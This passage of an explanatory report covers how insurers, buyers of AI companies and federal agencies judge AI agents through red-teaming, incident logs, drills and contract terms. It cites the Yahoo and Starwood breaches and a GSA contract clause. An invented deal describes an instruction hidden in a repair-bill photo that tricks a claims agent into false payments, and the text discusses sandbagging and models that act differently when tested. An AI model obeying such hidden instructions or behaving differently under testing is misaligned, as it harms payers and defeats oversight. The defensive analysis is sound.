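Incident response can directly affect how much an insurer might lose. AIUC suggests that financial institutions track the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions, and the time needed to detect, contain and reverse mistakes. An agent that can issue 200 refunds an hour, each worth up to $100, could lose up to $120,000 if the company takes six hours to notice and stop it. If detection and containment take one hour, the maximum is $20,000. An insurer could therefore justify a lower premium for a company that had demonstrated the shorter time in an unannounced drill than for one that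 had only a written failure plan.

The value of red-teaming is harder to price because an insurer needs to know how often the flaws it finds would have led to claims. Many customers may also use the same model. If 100 insured agents share a flaw, certifying each one does little to protect the insurer from 100 claims in the same week. AIUC acknowledges a related danger, that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

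No published data appear to link AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 certification to fewer or smaller losses. AIUC-1 has existed only since 2025, so there has been little time to collect any. As with maturity scores, a proper test would probably need hundreds of certified companies and hundreds of uncertified ones. Researchers would also have to account for the possibility that companies with good security are more likely to seek certification.

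As a simpler first step, AIUC and its insurance partners could publish whether certified agents that did badly in the quarterly tests went on to cause more losses, since AIUC has the test results and the insurers have the claims.

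## How buyers of AI companies and systems examine these practices

A company that buys an AI business takes on its flaws and past incidents, so it has good reason to check more than a certificate. It does this through due diligence, the investigation a buyer makes before committing to a purchase. The seller has a large advantage because its staff have watched the system fail and decided which failures to record, while the buyer has limited time and sees mostly what the seller provides.

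### Yahoo and Starwood

Two older purchases involved ordinary data breaches, not AI, but they illustrate how an incident record can mislead a buyer.

On 23 July 2016, Verizon agreed to buy Yahoo's operating business for $4.83 billion. Yahoo revealed a breach of about 500 million accounts in September and another of 1 billion in December, according to UPI (2017). The US financial regulator, the SEC (2018), found that Yahoo's security team had learned within days of a December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. Senior managers and the legal department also learned of the theft, but Yahoo did not investigate it properly or tell its auditors or outside lawyers. Its public filings described breaches only as a risk. Yahoo's successor company later paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

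Fortune (2017) reported that Verizon's chief executive suggested a price cut of up to $925 million, which Yahoo's board refused. On 21 February 2017, the companies announced a cut of $350 million, or about 7%. Yahoo would also pay half of any later cash liabilities from customers' lawsuits and most government investigations, and remain responsible for shareholder lawsuits and SEC investigations. Verizon agreed not to count the breaches when deciding whether Yahoo had met certain conditions for completing the sale, which made it harder for Verizon to withdraw. The announcement does not separate the cost of the breaches from the cost of hiding one.

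Marriott bought the hotel company Starwood in 2016 for $13 billion, a price given in Treasury & Risk's *Marriott to pay 52m upgrade cybersecurity to settle probes* (2024). Intruders had been in Starwood's systems since about July 2014, and nobody noticed until September 2018. By then they had accessed 339 million guest records, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which accused the companies of inadequate logging and monitoring. Marriott had some warning, because Starwood told customers about a separate theft of payment card data four days after Marriott announced the purchase in November 2015.

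The UK's data protection regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million (ICO, 2020). The fine covered only May to September 2018, when Marriott already owned Starwood (Bird & Bird, *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*). In 2024, Marriott agreed to pay another $52 million to 49 US states and the District of Columbia.

If Yahoo had shown its buyer an incident log that omitted these intrusions, interviews and internal messages might have exposed the omission, because Yahoo staff knew about them. Starwood had not detected its intrusion, so it would have left it out of the log without any intent to deceive. To check the log, Marriott would have had to look for intruders itself or test whether Starwood's monitoring could detect one. A seller's promise that it knew of no undisclosed breaches would have been false at Yahoo, but the undetected intrusion would not have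 made it false at Starwood.

An empty incident log is more reassuring when the seller monitors its AI systems well. Suppose 40% of similar companies had a serious AI incident last year. If the seller would have detected and recorded 90% of such incidents, an empty log lowers the probability that it had one to about 6%. If the seller would have recorded only 20%, the probability is still about 35%.

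### What lawyers tell buyers to request

The law firm Reed Smith has published two guides for buyers of AI companies. One of them, *AI deals, no illusions*, advises buyers to examine safety cases, red teams, escalation paths, fail-safes for high-stakes uses and the history of incident response, and to find out what insurance covers harm caused by the AI.

The other guide covers testing in more detail. It recommends that the seller disclose red-team findings, safety incident reports, unexplained model behaviour and everything it did in response. It also recommends that the buyer ask for testing logs, evaluation records and internal messages to check that the disclosure is complete. Such a check would have been useful at Yahoo, where the people preparing public filings worked in a different department from the people who understood the breach.

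Reed Smith also recommends giving the buyer a right to attack the system before the purchase is complete. The two sides agree on a protocol that protects the seller's trade secrets and working systems. They also agree in advance on how serious a finding must be to require a remedy, and whether that remedy is a repair, a lower price, compensation or cancellation.

One reason for independent testing is sandbagging, which Reed Smith defines as concealing an AI system's real capabilities, limitations or safety characteristics. A seller might do this deliberately, but a model might also behave better when it detects a test, in which case the seller may know no more than the buyer.

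The firm nevertheless wants sellers to state that their models contain no mechanism, even an unintended one, that is likely to detect tests and change the model's behaviour in ways that undermine those tests. No seller can be sure of that today. The statement is still useful because it settles who pays if it is false, but it is not a test result.

The guides set no testing interval and no time limit for containment. They call for red-teaming in proportion to each system's risk, so the buyer has to judge whether four tests a year were enough. The guides are lawyers' advice on what to ask for, so they do not show how often sellers agree.

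Black Duck, which sells pre-purchase software audits, treats a missing incident response history as a red flag, even though a seller with no incidents on record may look safer than one with a long list. This is sensible for a company whose agents have handled thousands of real tasks, but a start-up that launched last month may have had little time to build up a history.

### Evidence from AI deals

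Little public evidence shows that red-teaming or incident history has changed the price, terms or outcome of an AI deal. Reed Smith's guides recommend contract terms but cite no purchase in which those terms made a difference.

Bain & Company, a consultancy that helps clients with due diligence, reports that most acquirers it talks to have abandoned a deal after investigating AI. Bain's five questions for buyers concern the target's business model, its market and prices, its competitors, possible product improvements and cost savings, so the abandoned deals do not show that buyers found unsafe systems. In one example, Bain's team built a prototype that convinced an investor that competitors could challenge an AI healthcare company more easily than expected, but this did not show whether the company's product could harm a patient.

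Secrecy probably explains part of the gap. Contracts to buy private companies often stay confidential, and a buyer who drops a deal after finding a flaw has little reason to announce it. The Yahoo figures became public because two listed companies had to revise a deal they had already announced. Law firms and insurers could fill the gap by publishing anonymous aggregate data on how many AI purchases included a test before closing, how many tests found a serious flaw, and how the price changed.

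The Yahoo deal shows that security incidents can change a purchase price, but not whether or how much a missed red-team exercise would.

### An invented purchase

Suppose a software company offers $50 million for a start-up whose AI agent settles small claims for insurers. The agent makes 200,000 payments a year, each up to $1,000, without human approval.

The buyer requests the agent's version history, two years of red-team reports, the repair log, the incident and near-miss log, the response plan and the insurance policy. The seller provides eight quarterly red-team reports, all on versions in use at the time, and a repair log with nothing overdue. In its response plan, the seller commits to halting the agent within 30 minutes. The incident log is empty. From these documents alone, the buyer would probably conclude that the company was well run.

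The buyer draws 600 of last year's payments at random from the bank records, so that the sample does not depend on what the agent logged. Experienced claims staff recheck them and find that six broke the agent's rules, for example because a required document was missing. The error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.2%. That implies about 2,000 improper payments, with a plausible range of 700 to 4,300. At an average of $300 each, the start-up may owe its customers about $600,000, with a range of about $0.2 million to $1.3 million.

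Each of these payments was an AI incident and should have been logged. The buyer searches staff messages and learns that a support worker reported two of them in March. An engineer changed the system prompt, but nobody logged the incidents. The start-up therefore resembles Yahoo, whose staff knew about a breach before the sale, for those two payments, and Starwood, which had not detected its breach, for the rest.

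The buyer hires an independent red team to attack a copy of the agent connected to a dummy payment system. The seller worries that a buyer who withdraws will leave with a list of the agent's weaknesses, so the testers report only severity and success rates until the purchase is complete. The attacks described in the seller's own reports all fail, but a new attack using an instruction hidden in a photograph of a repair bill gets the agent to pay a false claim in 30 of 200 attempts.

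The testers also submit 500 ordinary claims twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic details. They see no clear difference in the agent's decisions, so the agent is unlikely to behave very differently when a claim looks like a test. However, a test of 500 claims could easily miss a rare hidden trigger.

The buyer runs a response drill by making the copy of the agent approve every claim. At the start-up, only the chief executive knows the date. An alert goes out after ten minutes, but the only person the response plan authorises to halt the agent left the company in the spring, and staff take four hours to find someone else to approve the halt. The start-up then gives its on-call engineers that authority, and a second unannounced drill takes 25 minutes.

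The quarterly reports were genuine and on time, yet the start-up had a serious flaw, an incomplete incident log, and a plan that did not work. The sample check and the drill were fairly cheap compared with a $50 million price.

### Turning findings into contract terms

The buyer can deal with a finding in several ways. A price cut works when both sides can estimate the cost of the problem. A holdback is part of the price that the buyer, or a third party, keeps for a fixed time to cover possible claims. A warranty is a statement of fact in the contract that entitles the buyer to compensation if it is false. A condition of closing is something that must happen before the buyer has to complete the purchase.

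| Finding | Main uncertainty | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up needs better payment monitoring, at a cost of $400,000 | Small | Cut the price by $400,000 |
| Customers may reclaim improper payments | The amount | Hold back $1.3 million for 24 months and deduct actual claims |
| A hidden instruction can trigger false payments | Whether the repair will work | Make a successful retest a condition of closing |
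| There may be other incidents | Whether they exist | Obtain a warranty that there were none beyond those disclosed, whether or not the seller knew |

The buyer would pay $48.3 million at closing and up to $1.3 million later.

A holdback is fairer than a price cut for the improper payments because nobody knows how much customers will reclaim. If the buyer cut the price by the central estimate of $600,000 and customers reclaimed $1.3 million, the buyer would lose $700,000. If customers reclaimed only $200,000, the seller would have given up $400,000 too much.

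The retest needs careful wording because a strict pass mark could fail a well-repaired agent. By Kaur's formula, 299 attacks without a success would give 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. But if the repair had cut the true rate to 0.2%, the agent would still have a 45% chance of failing, since a single success would be enough. The contract could instead allow up to three successes in 773 attempts. This gives about the same confidence, and an agent with a 0.2% rate would pass about 93% of the time. The larger test costs more, but it makes it less likely that chance will decide a $50 million sale.

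The warranty covers what the investigation missed. Sellers usually prefer to promise only what they know, which in a case like Starwood's would leave the buyer with nothing to claim. Buyers can insure against false warranties, but Reed Smith warns them to expect exclusions for known problems and some regulatory risks. Once due diligence has uncovered the improper payments, the insurer will probably not cover them, so the holdback has to. The contract should also specify whether the buyer can claim on a warranty it already suspected was false, because the law on this varies by jurisdiction.

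Reed Smith suggests keeping holdbacks for 18 to 24 months. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 and discovered the intrusion in September 2018, so 18 months would have been too short, and even 24 might not have been enough. A longer holdback protects the buyer better, but the seller waits longer for its money while someone else runs the system.

Testing soon after the purchase makes the holdback more useful. Reed Smith recommends security testing within 60 to 90 days of closing, which leaves more than a year to make a claim. By then, however, the buyer may have connected the agent to new data or changed its model, and the two sides could argue over who caused a flaw. They can avoid much of this by keeping a copy of the system and its logs from the day of closing.

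These terms depend on bargaining power as well as evidence. Verizon asked for a price cut of up to $925 million and got $350 million. A start-up with three other bidders might refuse the drill, the holdback and the broad warranty, leaving the buyer to accept the risk or walk away.

### When an organisation buys a system

A customer that buys only an AI system, rather than the company that makes it, can rarely read the supplier's internal messages or run an unannounced drill with its staff. The customer relies mostly on the tests the contract allows and on what the supplier must disclose.

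The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has written such terms into a new contract clause. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own purchasing rules so that it could apply before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers purchases of chatbots, agents and similar products based on language models that handle government data. It does not cover tools that contractors use only internally.

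The clause gives the government and its contractors several rights and duties:

- The government may run automated assessments of the model for safety, truthfulness, bias and other factors that it chooses.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor must report a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or worsens performance within seven calendar days.
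- The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

The right to test is potentially the strongest of these, because an agency can choose its own attacks instead of relying on the supplier's reports. But the right doesn't set how often testing happens, and an agency that never uses it learns nothing from it. Automated assessments may also miss flaws that a skilled human tester would find.

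The seven-day notice can trigger retesting only if the contractor recognises that a change has made the model worse. A contractor that expects a change to be minor, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, might send no notice. Even with notice, if an agency hears about a change after seven days and then tests it for 20 business days, the typical minimum in the EU code, it will have used the weaker version for about five weeks unless it suspends the model. An agency could ask for notice before such changes so that its testers could check the new version first.

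A violation of the clause is also different from an AI incident, because an agent could give a citizen harmful advice without its supplier breaking the contract. An agency that wants to hear about such incidents should therefore check that its signed contract requires the supplier to report them.

The power to suspend use is a legal form of containment. It helps only if someone also has the technical means to stop the system, and an agency that depends on the system needs another way to do the work. Removing the system can also be expensive. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so on a $2 million order the agency would pay any such costs above $500,000.

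Some critics think the government's testing powers are too vague. The assessments can look for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says different people could understand this term very differently. Contractors must also provide documents and testing methods on request, but these relate to "unbiased AI principles" and might not show whether an attacker can take over an agent. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, sees many improvements over the drafts but worries that parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

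The clause applies to GSA's contracts, but other agencies may adopt similar requirements. The law firm Bradley (2026) says a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-22, directs all agencies to do so.

A hospital or small business usually has less bargaining power than the federal government and may have to accept the supplier's standard contract, but it can still limit what an AI agent may do. For the first three months, a clinic could let a scheduling agent propose appointments but not book them. Staff would compare its proposals with their own decisions, try attacking it and practise switching it off. If the results were good, the clinic could let the agent book routine appointments, and withdraw that permission after any update until staff had repeated the checks.
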